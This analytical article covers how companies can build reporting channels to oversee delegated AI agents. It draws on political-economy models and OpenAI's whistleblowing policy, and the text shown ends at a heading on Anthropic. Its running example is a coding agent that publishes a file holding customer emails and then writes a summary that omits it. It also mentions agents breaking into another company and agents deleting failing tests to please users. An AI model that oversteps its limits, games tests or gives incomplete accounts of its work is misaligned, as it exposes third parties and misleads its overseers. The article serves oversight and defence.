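# Internal reporting channels for monitoring delegated AI agents

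## What a reporting channel for AI agents is and what it is for

A reporting channel for AI agents is any agreed way for a person to report what an agent did to people who can act on it. It can be a chat thread, a ticket queue, a form that goes to a safety team or an anonymous hotline. Companies had such channels for software faults, accidents and fraud long before they had AI agents, and much of the best research on how they work concerns human conduct. Only some of that research applies to AI agents.

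A delegated AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and a set of tools and then takes many steps on someone's behalf without approval of each step. An example is a coding agent that is asked to fix the failing tests and publish the new version, and then spends three hours reading files, running commands and uploading the result. A chatbot that answers a question about tax law is not a delegated agent. People delegate so that they do not have to watch, so they often learn what the agent did late, or from somebody else. An agent can also cause damage outside the company that runs it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

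Every such agent has, or should have, an owner, the team or manager responsible for its work. The owner usually has the power to stop the agent but is also the one a report may embarrass or delay, and this combination causes much of the trouble with reporting channels.

Many other people can notice misbehaviour. Staff who use the agent see its output every day. On-call engineers, who take turns answering alarms about live systems, see its odd traffic at night. Safety staff read transcripts of its work, as do the contractors who grade them, though the contractors often have no account on the company's internal chat. Outside the company, misbehaviour may be noticed by customers, security researchers who probe the product for faults, and third parties whose data or property the agent touched, who may not know that an agent was involved. None of them sees everything. *Open Problems in AI Incident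 Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signs of an incident can be scattered across partner companies, cloud providers and the developers who build on a model.

They also find no agreed definition of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the European Union's AI Act counts an event as a "serious incident" only if harm has occurred. The broader definition is more useful inside a company. Under that definition, an incident report describes what an agent did, whether or not a person was at fault or anyone was hurt.

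### One report from start to finish

Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to release a new version of a library that anyone can download. The company tells the agent to keep one file internal, a list of test accounts that includes some real customers' email addresses. The tests fail when the package lacks this file, so the agent adds it. The tests then pass, and the agent publishes the package and writes in its summary that the release is complete and all tests pass.

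*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps Microsoft uses to handle faults in its AI cloud services: detection, triage, diagnosis and mitigation. These steps suit a process in which software raises most of the alarms. A person who notices something also has to decide whether and where to report it, and afterwards wants to hear what happened as a result.

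Someone first has to notice the problem. Two days after the release, a support engineer on another team happens to see the file when she downloads the package to answer a customer's question. If she had read only the agent's summary, she would have noticed nothing wrong, because everything in it is true. She might also have seen the file and assumed that a colleague had published it on purpose.

Now she has to decide whether to say anything. She needs help every week from the team that owns the agent. She may think that someone must have reported the file already, or that she has misread the rule. She may also fear retaliation, meaning any harm a reporter suffers because of the report, from dismissal to quiet exclusion from meetings. If she decides not to report, the company has no record of that decision, so it can't tell from the number of reports whether the agent is behaving well or staff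 are keeping quiet.

Suppose she decides to speak but finds the report awkward to send. The ethics hotline's form requires the name of the employee responsible, and there isn't one. The security queue requires a type of software vulnerability. She posts in the owner's chat thread but leaves out the version number, and messages about the next release push hers out of view.

If somebody does pick up the report, they triage it, deciding how serious it is, who should handle it and how fast. This can go wrong if a tired engineer reads "test accounts" and marks it low priority, or if the security team passes it to the release team, which passes it to the agent's owner. Chen and colleagues found that many incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services moved from team to team, which they attributed to people rather than monitors having reported them. Incidents in these services took 1.12 time units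 on average to mitigate, against 0.65 for other services (Microsoft does not disclose the real units). The data run from June 2020 to February 2024 and cover degraded performance, failed deployments and bad outputs, so the figures do not apply to agents that break rules. The routing problem probably does, since it is even less obvious who should deal with a stray file than with a slow server.

The investigators then need to know what the agent did, step by step, and under which instructions. Sidhu and colleagues list logs of the agent's actions and of changes to its task and permissions, and, on the human side, a record of the safeguards and approval routes in force at the time. They warn that the memory systems of existing agents may not keep enough of this information. If the company kept only the closing summary, it has only the agent's own account of what happened. If the owner runs the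 investigation, the person who wrote the instructions also judges whether they were clear.

Action can mean deleting the file, withdrawing the agent's permission to publish, or pausing the agent. An engineer who can delete a file at midnight may have no authority to do more. The report must then be escalated, which means passing it to someone with more authority, including authority to stop the agent. Otherwise the company repairs the damage and leaves the cause. Cloud engineers often do the same. In the incidents that Chen and colleagues analysed, bugs in code were the cause of 21.5%, but changes to code made up only 7.6% of the fixes, because engineers on a tight deadline chose quick fixes, such as returning to the previous version. Returning to the previous version of the package would not change what the coding agent puts in the next one.

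Last, someone should reply to the support engineer. This step is easy to drop because everyone else now regards the matter as closed. But a reporter who hears nothing has little reason to report again, and she may know something the investigators do not. In this case, she checks and finds that an old download link still leads to the file.

### When an incident report turns into whistleblowing

In the story so far an agent broke a rule, and perhaps no person did anything wrong. Change one fact. The release manager saw the file on the first day, knew that the agent had done the same thing in two earlier releases, and let it run because a customer was waiting. Someone who reports this is whistleblowing: reporting that people or an organisation did wrong, to someone who can act on it, inside or outside. (Whether the law protects the reporter is a separate matter, with definitions of its own.)

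Reports about an agent need different handling from reports about its owner. The owner is often the right person to receive the first kind, but the second should go to someone else. Reporting the owner is also riskier for the reporter, because people are more likely to take revenge over an accusation than over a bug report.

A report about an agent can become a report about a person without anyone intending it. The support engineer reports the file on Monday, and the manager answers "known issue" and closes the ticket. On Friday the agent publishes the file again, and she writes a second message. It repeats the facts about the agent and adds that the manager knew by Monday. She may still think of it as a bug report. If the only channel is the owner's queue, her message goes to the person it implicates. If she takes it to the misconduct hotline instead, the staff there may see a software problem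 and send it back to the owner. A company can guard against both by having whoever triages reports ask who knew and since when, and by giving that person a way to escalate without going through the owner.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists' standard terms for oversight that relies on complaints come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which distinguishes two ways the US Congress can watch the government agencies to which it has delegated power. In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer inspects a sample of the activity on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures by which affected people can complain, and then acts on the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that Congress had chosen fire alarms, which took less effort, and had not neglected oversight as critics charged.

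Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, restate the case for alarms: they notify the overseer with little or no effort on the overseer's part, and officials who expect an alarm may behave better in advance. The deterrent effect carries over to AI only in part. An agent's owner may be deterred because it has a reputation to protect, but whether the agent itself acts differently because someone might complain depends on how its developers trained it, and it would be unwise to count on the agent being deterred.

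Reports of problems do not replace inspection. Even in Congress, committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, as MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note. Someone must also act on a report for the problem to be fixed. Hall and Miler (2008) remark that scholars know much about the rules that let Congress control agencies but far less about when individual legislators intervene.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, classify an overseer's information by its source, and their categories fit AI agents well. The overseer can investigate directly, rely on the agent's own report, or listen to a knowledgeable third party. Investigating directly takes time and defeats much of the purpose of delegating. The agent has the information but may not reveal it, as when the coding agent's summary didn't mention the file. A third party saves the overseer work but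 may have reasons to mislead her. They argue that if none of these sources lets her tell helpful actions from harmful ones, delegating amounts to abdicating.

An automated monitor is software that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and raises alerts without a human reporter. It counts as a patrol because it inspects whether or not anyone has complained. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI providers layer such monitors: fast filters check inputs and outputs, slower classifiers examine whatever the filters flagged, and periodic reviews go through the logs in bulk. Such monitoring weakens the old objection that patrols cost too much, but some of the cost returns because people have to check the alerts, which increase with the number of agents.

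A monitor can follow every step of every run, including when the coding agent copied the file, which no customer could have seen. But it mostly finds what its designers thought to look for. Chen and colleagues reproduce an alert from a Microsoft monitor that fires when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour. The coding agent's release would have passed such a check because nothing failed.

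People who know what the work was for can notice, for example, that the company had promised a customer to keep a file private, or that a fluent answer is wrong. Engineers, customers and other people reported 38.3% of the incidents in Microsoft's generative-AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to how new the AI services were, with nearly half still in development or preview, and partly to monitors that engineers had adapted from other kinds of service. Both causes may fade, so the figure does not predict what share of agent incidents people will report. Some harm will probably still go unseen by providers. Sidhu and colleagues argue that when the effects are spread thinly over many people, a company may depend entirely on those people to report them.

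Human reporters are also limited by their own interests. Bawn (1994) writes in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that fire alarms are by definition groups affected by the decisions, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Their reports can also be one-sided. Cameron and Gordon, discussing work by the economist Canice Prendergast, give the example of students, who complain about an unexpectedly low grade but never about an unexpectedly high one. Users of an AI agent are in much the same position. They will report an agent that refuses a task or breaks their build, but not one that finishes their work on time by breaking a rule. To catch that kind of misbehaviour, a company needs its monitors, or people who gain nothing from the result.

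### Selective tolerance

An organisation that relies on alarms also decides, deliberately or by habit, which ones it will listen to. Selective tolerance means welcoming reports on some subjects, from some sources or at some times, while discouraging or ignoring others. Unlike triage, which ranks reports after they arrive, it also affects whether people send them at all. It need not involve ill will. Bawn notes that Congress can make it easier for chosen groups to reach an agency, and a company does something similar when it gives its engineers a one-click form and its contractors a general e-mail address.

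It takes five forms:

- By subject. Managers thank staff who report leaked files. When someone reports that the agent's summaries leave things out, they treat it as a quibble about style.
- By source. An employee gets an answer within a day. A contractor who sends the same report hears that contractors should take concerns to their staffing agency.
- By severity. The form asks for the cost of the damage and does not accept zero, so nobody can report the file that a colleague caught an hour before publication. Lawmakers can select in this way too: the EU AI Act makes only serious incidents reportable.
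- By timing. An engineer who questions the agent's permission to publish gets a meeting about it in March. In the week before a launch, the same question gets her a request to be a team player.
- By audience. The team discusses the agent's faults freely in its own thread, and the manager objects when someone copies in the safety committee.

Most of these have a defence that sounds reasonable on its own, such as that contractors lack context or that launch weeks are busy. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that a wider duty to report puts a heavier burden on the people who write and read the reports, but they also cite the counterargument that harms which look trivial individually can be severe in total. The forms can also combine. If a contractor comes across a near miss in launch week, her status, the lack of damage and the timing all count against reporting it, and she may be the only person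 who has read the transcript.

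## What formal models predict when only some reports are welcome

If the contractor who discovers a near miss in launch week doesn't report it, the company sees the same empty report queue as if the agent had done nothing wrong. The more likely people were to report problems, the more an empty queue should reassure a manager. Economists and political scientists have built models that explain why someone who noticed a problem would stay quiet, and why the person in charge might prefer that. These models are about police officers, provincial officials and employees, so applying them to AI agents requires inference.

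### What silence is worth

Suppose a coding agent has a 30% chance of having a serious fault, such as a habit of publishing files that should stay internal. If it has the fault, people will have 20 chances to notice it over the next month. Each chance leads to a report with probability q, independently of the others. Nobody reports a fault that does not exist. No report arrives during the month.

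A sound agent always produces silence. A faulty one produces it only if all 20 occasions pass without a report, which has probability (1 − q)²⁰. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, weighs these two routes to an empty queue against each other:

Chance of a fault after silence = 0.3 × (1 − q)²⁰ ÷ (0.3 × (1 − q)²⁰ + 0.7)

| q | Chance that a real fault goes unreported | Chance of a fault after silence |
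|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | about 4 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 0.05 | 36% | 13% |
| 0.01 | 82% | 26% |

When q is 0.5, an empty queue is close to proof that the agent is sound. When q is 0.01, a month without complaints lowers the manager's estimate that the agent is unsound only from 30% to 26%. Discouraging reports therefore makes silence much less informative. The manager may not notice, because the queue looks the same in every row of the table and she can't tell which row applies unless she knows q.

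The table also shows that managers who want fewer reports can reduce reporting somewhat without making silence much less reliable. When q drops from 0.5 to 0.2, the chance of a fault after silence is still only half a percent. It rises sharply when q falls to a few percent. The company also doesn't need to hear from everybody. Five people who each report with probability 0.5 leave a 1.3% chance of a fault after silence, about a tenth of the chance with twenty people at 0.05. But the five must be in a position to see the fault. If only the contractors read the transcripts and the company excludes them from reporting, the chance stays at 30% however candid the rest of the staff are.

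The top row is reassuring mostly because it assumes the 20 occasions are independent. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance of something silencing everybody at once, such as a threat from the agent's owner or a freeze on new tickets before a launch. Even with q at 0.5, the chance of a fault after silence is then about 8%, and adding observers won't lower it. Twenty people who have all read the same summary by the agent aren't independent either, since they all miss whatever it leaves out. People also take account of each other. Suppose each of five observers would report with probability 0.2, but each of twenty with probability only 0.05 because they assume someone else has already reported. Silence then leaves a 12% chance of a fault with five observers and 13% with twenty, so the extra observers don't make silence more reassuring.

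Dependence can do more damage when the observers need each other's support. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who may abuse several others and the potential victims, who decide whether to accuse him. If conviction would cost him far more than he gains from the crime, having abused one person makes him less inclined to abuse a second. A victim therefore has reason to think that he spared the others and that she would be the only accuser, which makes her less willing to accuse him. Accusations can then become almost worthless as evidence, and abuse is frequent. One remedy in the paper is to reduce the punishment.

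This result probably applies to agent owners who do wrong. A company that dismisses a manager over any confirmed report may end up with fewer reliable reports. For faults in the agents, the correlation should instead be positive. An agent that published one team's private file is more likely to have published another's, so a person who notices the fault can expect others to notice it too.

### Reporters whom someone can threaten

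A threat from the owner was one of the things that could silence everybody at once. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, study such threats in a game with three players: a principal who can intervene, a suspect who may be misbehaving, and a monitor who could report him. The principal wants to intervene when there is misbehaviour but can't verify the monitor's reports. The suspect can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

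If a safety team investigates every report and nothing else, an investigation proves to the agent's owner that somebody reported. The owner can then threaten to punish staff if an investigation occurs. If the threat works, nobody reports and no investigation follows, so the owner silences staff without ever punishing anyone. Chassang and Padró i Miquel write that a principal (here, the safety team) who is too responsive to information shuts down communication.

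The remedy is to respond less predictably. Suppose the team investigates 25% of the silent groups, chosen at random, and 75% of the groups it has a report about. Speaking up then raises the chance of retaliation from 25% to 75%, so it adds only half of the threatened harm, on average, instead of all of it. Carrying out the threat also hurts the owner more, because it now means punishing staff who kept quiet. The drawback is that the company wastes some investigations and does not follow up a quarter of reports at once. Garbling works on the same principle. It adds known random noise to recorded reports so that no single report proves who complained, and researchers have since tried it in a field experiment.

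A reporter whose warning is in the quarter chosen at random to get no immediate action may conclude that nobody cares, since to her this looks just like selective tolerance. But the random draw doesn't depend on the report's subject or sender, and the team can still tell her in confidence that it has the report and may act later.

The model applies to AI agents with little change if the agent's owner takes the suspect's place. An agent ordinarily has no power over the person who reports it, but its owner may write that person's performance review or decide whether to renew their contract. If the report delays a launch, the owner has a reason to use that power against them.

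### Staff who say what the boss believes

Reports can lose their value even when nobody makes a threat. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considers a firm that rewards its workers' effort according to a supervisor's subjective judgement of their work. This gives the workers an incentive to conform to the supervisor's opinion, so the firm may do better to give up incentive pay to keep them honest. The model also predicts that such firms will centralise more of their decisions.

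A reviewer might check a coding agent's transcripts for a manager who is sure the agent is safe. If he judges her work by his own impression, she has a reason to find what he expects. If she writes "no serious fault" 95% of the time when the agent is sound and 80% of the time when it is not, her clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 30% to about 27%, an even smaller shift than silence produced at q = 0.01. The manager will probably be more confident than that, because he now has a document that supports his view.

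The trade-off between effort and honesty may not be inevitable. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, gets the worker both to work hard and to report honestly. It is unclear whether a company could write such a contract for people who review agents. An easier precaution is to have someone other than the agent's owner judge the reviewers' work. This follows from Prendergast's argument, although that argument is not about AI.

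### Complaints from one side only

A later model, in Prendergast's *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003), applies when users complain if an agent refuses a task but not if it breaks a rule to finish one. Prendergast shows that such complaints leave a gap in the overseer's knowledge and also push the official who receives the requests towards granting them.

The players are a client who wants a benefit, an official who grants or denies it, and a principal who oversees the official. The client should get the benefit in half the cases. He knows whether he is entitled to it, but wants it either way. The official can find out with effort, but she sometimes gets it wrong. The principal knows nothing unless he investigates, which costs money and always reveals the truth. If he finds an error, he corrects it and penalises the official. Clients complain only when the official has wrongly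 turned them down, because a client with a benefit he shouldn't have keeps quiet.

Now put yourself in the official's place when her evidence says "deny". Let p be the probability that her evidence is right. If she denies, she faces a penalty when she is wrong and the principal investigates the complaint. If she gives in, there is no complaint, and she faces a penalty only when her evidence was right and the principal happens to check a case that nobody complained about. She will deny honestly only if

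(1 − p) × chance of investigation after a complaint ≤ p × chance of investigation after an uncontested approval.

Suppose p is 0.6 and the principal investigates every complaint and 40% of uncontested approvals, matching the 40% of those approvals that are wrong. The official gives in, because an honest denial carries a 40% risk of a penalty and giving in carries a 24% risk (0.6 × 0.4). In Prendergast's 2003 model, the principal responds by ignoring some valid complaints and checking more of the cases in which nobody complained. If the cost of investigating rises with the square of its probability, the best policy for this official under his equations is to investigate 79% of complaints and 53% of uncontested approvals. For an official who is right 80% of the time, the figures are 95% and 24%.

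The principal should ignore more of the valid complaints about an official when she is less competent, because an official who is unsure of her ground has the most to fear from a complaint and is the quickest to give in. This policy has drawbacks familiar from real bureaucracies. The principal investigates more often on average yet corrects fewer mistakes, and clients are worse off than they would be if the principal investigated where the errors were. Decisions also take longer, because an official who has gathered more evidence is less afraid of being wrong.

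This problem arises only because clients want the benefit whether or not they should have it. If they complained about every error, including errors in their favour, it would disappear. In *Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002), feedback improves decisions when consumers and the principal want similar things, but it can make matters worse when they want different things, and restricting complaints may then be efficient.

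The model can also apply to an AI agent in place of the official, although the agent does not fear for its job. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to delete a failing test so that the release can go out. The user complains if the agent refuses, but if it agrees, the user is happy and the owner's figures improve. Developers who tune the agent to reduce complaints would therefore teach it to give in, and an owner who sets its permissions by the number of complaints would encourage the same behavior. This is an inference from the model, but it relies only on the model's starting assumption that complaints are one-sided.

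The model's remedy looks better for AI agents than for police officers. Its drawback is that the principal ignores valid complaints, which is necessary only because checking uncontested cases is expensive. A company can have an automated monitor read the log of every run. If the company also investigates every complaint, the condition above sets how accurate the monitor must be. For an agent that judges requests correctly 80% of the time, the monitor must catch at least a quarter of the approvals that the agent had reason to refuse. At 60% it must catch two thirds. The calculation treats an approval the monitor misses as a case that was never investigated, and it assumes that somebody acts on what the monitor finds.

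### Rulers who let some criticism through

In Prendergast's models, the person at the top wants to know the truth. Political scientists have also modelled rulers who want information about their subordinates but fear what the public will do with it. Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, argues that such rulers may do best to permit investigative reporting on lower officials and adjust how much they allow according to social tension.

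*Deliberately Incomplete Press Censorship* (Lorentzen 2009), an early draft that may differ from the published version, sets out the mechanism in detail. A central government oversees many local officials, each in charge of a community. Some officials get a chance to steal, and the government cannot see whether they take it. Each community knows whether its own prospects are good or bad. Those prospects depend partly on its official's honesty and partly on national conditions, such as growth and inequality, which nobody observes directly. Journalists report on communities that are doing badly, and the government punishes the officials in charge. Communities that are doing badly would gain from a successful revolt. A revolt is more likely to succeed when more communities join, so they use the news to estimate how many others are discontented.

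Suppose the government lets the press report bad news from at most 10% of communities. If 8% are doing badly, the press reports every case, and readers learn the true figure. If 30% are doing badly, the press reports only one case in three, and readers can infer that the true figure is at least 10%, but not whether it is 12% or 40%. Lorentzen shows that, under some conditions, a cap can leave communities too uncertain to revolt and still let through enough reports to deter theft. A government that relies on the press to control corruption should either set the cap as high as it safely can or not censor at all. A cap becomes more attractive the more the government would lose if it lost power.

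The drawback is that the government also censors its own information. If 30% of communities are in trouble and reports are capped at 10%, two thirds of the officials responsible escape notice, and the government does not know how bad things are. The share of bad news that reaches it shrinks as the amount of bad news grows.

For this to work, reporters must keep to local cases and not report the national total. Lorentzen quotes a saying Chinese journalists had for this rule, "swat flies but don't beat tigers". He also describes the Central Propaganda Department allowing reports on a scandal for a time and then stopping them, as it did after the Sichuan earthquake of 2008. This fits the model, but it would also fit a government that had no plan and was deciding what to do as events unfolded.

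Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin had already asked why some dictators allow freer media than others, in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009). In Lorentzen's summary of an earlier version, the dictator needs to control his officials and can use either the press or a secret police. A dictator with abundant natural resources is more likely to suppress the press and rely on the police, because oil income depends less on how well officials govern, so the information in a free press is less useful to him. In their model the media are either free or not, whereas Lorentzen's ruler can choose how much freedom to allow. Lorentzen's draft reaches the same conclusion about natural resources and adds that a weaker secret police makes a free press more attractive.

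In a company that runs AI agents, the leadership corresponds to the ruler and the agent owners to the officials. The leadership fears that customers will leave, a regulator will step in or staff will refuse to support a launch, much as the ruler fears a revolt. The models suggest that leaders will welcome a report about one bad run but object when somebody combines such reports. They also suggest that leaders will feel less need to hear from staff if the company has good automated monitors, which correspond to the secret police. That would be a mistake wherever staff see problems that monitors miss, such as a broken promise to a customer.

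Lorentzen's ruler learns the total from newspapers at the same time as the public, so he can't hide it from them without hiding it from himself. A company, however, can collect reports in a confidential queue, so leaders who worry about alarming customers can take in every report and restrict who sees the total. Limiting the reports themselves makes sense only for leaders who would rather not know, perhaps because a court may one day ask what they knew.

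The argument for a cap also assumes that the ruler controls it. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret censorship directives and found that the authorities were gradually banning fewer reports and guiding more of them. But provincial censors tended to hide local bad news that could hurt officials' careers, even though the press was supposed to help the centre watch those officials. A company has the same problem when an agent's owner can close tickets about the agent, and its leadership loses whatever it hoped to learn from a limited channel.

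### When a filter helps

The best reasons for filtering are that readers have limited time and some reports are wrong, which are more ordinary concerns than a fear of revolt. A safety team that gets 200 reports a week and has time to investigate 50 will, on average, miss three quarters of the real faults if it picks at random. It will do better with any method that puts the likelier or more harmful faults first.

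A filter can be worth having when people sometimes file false reports. In the earlier example of an agent with 20 occasions for a report, suppose each occasion produces a false report with probability 0.02 if the agent is sound. The chance of at least one false report is then 33%. If the team investigates only when it has two reports, the chance of a false investigation falls to 6%. If the agent is faulty and people report with probability 0.5 on each occasion, the team is practically certain to receive at least two reports, so the filter almost never prevents a needed investigation. An investigation now has an 88% chance of finding a real fault, up from 56% when a single report was enough.

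If people report with probability 0.05, the two-report rule reveals 26% of real faults, whereas acting on a single report would reveal 64%. The rule therefore hides most faults when staff are afraid to report, though it hides few when they report freely. It also tends to reduce reporting further, since a person who reports alone and sees nothing happen has less reason to report next time. A team that wants to require corroboration should first find out how freely people report. If it does not know, it can keep single reports and check the logs for corroboration itself.

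Refusing all reports on one subject can do more harm than discarding the same number at random, because it removes all the evidence on that subject instead of some of the evidence on every subject. If a company short of time discards half of all reports at random, q falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of a fault after silence is still only about 0.1%. If it discards the same number by refusing every report about misleading summaries, silence doesn't change the chance of that fault at all. Refusing reports from contractors has the same effect if only contractors could have seen the fault, as does refusing reports during launch week if that is when the agent gets new permissions.

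Some reports do harm when they spread. A description of how an agent got round a permission check can serve as instructions for anyone who wants to do the same. The support engineer's report about the published file might have the customers' addresses attached. A sensitive report in a queue that 500 people can open will eventually leak. These risks are a good reason to restrict who reads a report, but not to refuse it, because the problem it describes exists whether or not the company has heard about it.

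The chance of leaks can also make leaders less tolerant. In an extension of his published model, Lorentzen finds that a government may allow the press less freedom when more information is outside its control, for example on the internet. A company whose staff talk to journalists might likewise restrict its internal channel. Staff who can't get an answer inside the company would then have a stronger reason to go outside it, though the model was not designed to study this effect.

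In *Bureaucratic Responses*, Prendergast (2016) argues that bureaucracies often ignore their clients' most credible complaints because many of their services have no price. An ordinary firm can lose the customers it disappoints, but an internal platform team whose colleagues must use its agent is in some ways closer to a bureaucracy. A manager therefore can't assume that the most convincing reports will get attention on their own.

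### What logs and copies change

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the principal has to act on messages that nobody can verify. Reports about AI agents are often easier to check. The support engineer can name the exact version of a package that anyone can download. If a safety team can check a report against the log in ten minutes, a false alarm wastes little time, and the team has much less reason to require a second report. It can also open the investigation based on the log, without mentioning that anyone complained. This protects the reporter best if the team regularly reads the logs of randomly chosen runs, because the owner then can't infer from the team's interest in this run that someone complained. Reading random logs serves the same purpose as the random investigations in the model of intimidation, but takes much less work.

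Logs can also help identify the reporter. Many systems record who opened which transcript, and an owner who sees that only three people opened this one has a short list of suspects. The logs may also be incomplete, showing that the agent published the file but not that the release manager knew about it on Monday and decided to wait. The company still needs someone to report that, and that person still needs protection.

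Fifty customers who run the same coding agent largely run the same system, so a fault in the underlying model is likely to be present in all fifty, whereas human officials in different provinces may have little in common. Suppose that the initial chance of a fault is 30%, and that each customer has one chance to notice it and reports it with probability 0.05. A customer who knows only that she has no reports of her own should still put the chance of a fault at 29%. If a developer who collects reports from all fifty receives none, the chance is about 3%. One confirmed report is a warning to all fifty, so a company that discourages it also deprives the other 49 of that warning.

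This holds only for faults that the copies share. If the trouble came from one customer's instructions or a badly configured tool, the report is weak evidence about other copies, so investigators have to find out whether the fault is shared. Shared faults also make copies less useful as observers. If twenty copies of a model check the work of a twenty-first, they may all overlook the same thing, so their agreement should count for far less than that of twenty independent reviewers.

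## What AI companies' written policies invite, and where reports go

A manager can take reassurance from a lack of reports only if people who notice a fault are likely to report it. A written policy is one of the few ways a company can deliberately raise that likelihood, by telling staff which subjects are welcome, whom to tell and what will happen next. The policy is evidence of how the company designed its channels, but not of how a manager would handle an awkward report in the week of a product launch. Still, someone deciding whether to report often has only the policy's text to guide her, so an omission can deter her even if the company would have treated her well.

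The policies discussed here come from companies that develop AI models, and the best of them explicitly mention model behaviour. They therefore apply more directly to AI agents than models of police officers and provincial officials do, though a firm that only uses agents would still have to adapt the policies.

### How the policies became public

Until October 2024, no leading AI company had published its whistleblowing policy. According to The Verge, an open letter that June known as "Right to Warn" asked the companies to end non-disparagement clauses (contract terms that forbid criticism of the company), provide a verifiably anonymous way to report problems, let current and former staff raise concerns in public, and not retaliate. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* recounts that in July insiders complained that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements seemed to require them to get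 permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to bar such disclosures, and it published its policy a few months later.

OpenAI has since met some of the letter's demands, at least on paper. It prohibits retaliation, and it already had an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, opened in April 2024. It told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, that it has no non-disparagement clauses except where a person and the company have agreed not to disparage each other. But it has not given staff general freedom to speak publicly. In announcing its latest revision, OpenAI (2026) repeated that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. That limit could matter a good deal for reports about agents, because it is hard to explain what an agent did inside a company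 without describing the company's systems.

### Two routes at OpenAI

OpenAI's current Raising Concerns Policy, adopted on 12 January 2026, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns" (OpenAI, 2026). Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering health and safety at work. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The policy's examples include unsafe model behaviour, misleading outputs, weak monitoring and noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. A concern can qualify even if nobody did wrong and no harm occurred, so reports of near misses are welcome.

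The boundary between a safety concern and misconduct depends partly on intent, because OpenAI counts intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct. If a coding agent at OpenAI published a private file, reporting it would raise a safety concern, but the report would probably be about misconduct if a release manager knew that this broke a safety rule and let it happen. The person reporting often can't tell what the manager knew, even though that determines how OpenAI handles her report.

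Someone reporting misconduct at OpenAI can go to her manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest, then assigns the report to a team that gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether anyone broke a rule. OpenAI updates the reporter within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some kinds of cases, including retaliation, it may contact her again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes to ask how she is being treated.

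OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns through what it calls normal business channels, such as discussions during research, product development and launches. It asks staff to escalate concerns that these discussions are not addressing. Staff can also go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time, for instance if they feel uncomfortable raising the matter with their team. Compliance manages the Integrity Line and can exchange messages with reporters without learning their identities. OpenAI states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify a reporter, though details in the report may still do so.

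Compliance then reviews the concern with people who know the subject. They may conclude that the right people have already made the decision or are making it now. Otherwise, Compliance can escalate the concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for any of these steps and mentions no check for conflicts of interest. It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review is over.

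Contractors may have more trouble working out where to report. The policy covers them, but a footnote to its misconduct section asks them to report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A contractor who grades transcripts and finds that an agent lied about its work has no OpenAI employee to name in her report. The footnote doesn't formally apply to safety concerns, but she could easily think it does and report to a staffing agency that has never seen the agent.

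Staff must also be careful how they collect evidence. OpenAI lists taking its documents outside its IT systems as theft, unless the law protects the person who does it, and lists using unauthorised communication channels as a security violation. So an employee who notices a bad run is safer noting its number and the time than sending herself the transcript.

The ban on retaliation covers subtle harm, such as deliberately isolating someone, but not "honest feedback or performance management". A company needs some such exception so that it can still give a poor review to someone who has filed a report. But the exception also gives an obvious excuse to an agent's owner who wants to punish someone quietly.

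### A review instead of an investigation

OpenAI says its handling of safety concerns is not a formal investigation. It says it treats them differently from misconduct because evaluating them can require a lot of context and people can disagree about them in good faith. It also asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike was well intended, soundly reasoned and properly debated. If so, OpenAI argues, disagreement alone doesn't mean something has gone wrong.

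This makes sense for a question such as whether a model is safe enough to release, because well-informed people can disagree about it and an investigator's interviews would not settle it. Informal discussion is also fast. An engineer who messages the agent's owner may get the agent paused within the hour, and she might not have sent the message if it opened a formal case.

But many reports about agents raise questions of fact, such as whether the agent published the file, whether it was allowed to, and how often it has done this before. Answering them takes the kind of fact-finding that OpenAI describes only for misconduct. Its safety review is meant to establish whether the right people are deciding with enough information, so it can end with the finding that a well-informed manager chose to leave the fault alone. If that manager owns the agent, the reporter learns only that the manager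 she was worried about was entitled to decide.

The preference for normal channels also means that the owner will often hear the concern first. This is harmless if the owner wants to know, but an owner who would rather not know can discourage the reporter before anyone else hears about it. The lack of a deadline is also odd, since delay can be so harmful when an agent can repeat a mistake on its next run. OpenAI could keep the informal route and still promise to acknowledge reports promptly, and have someone outside the owner's team check the log.

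### Anthropic's narrower promise

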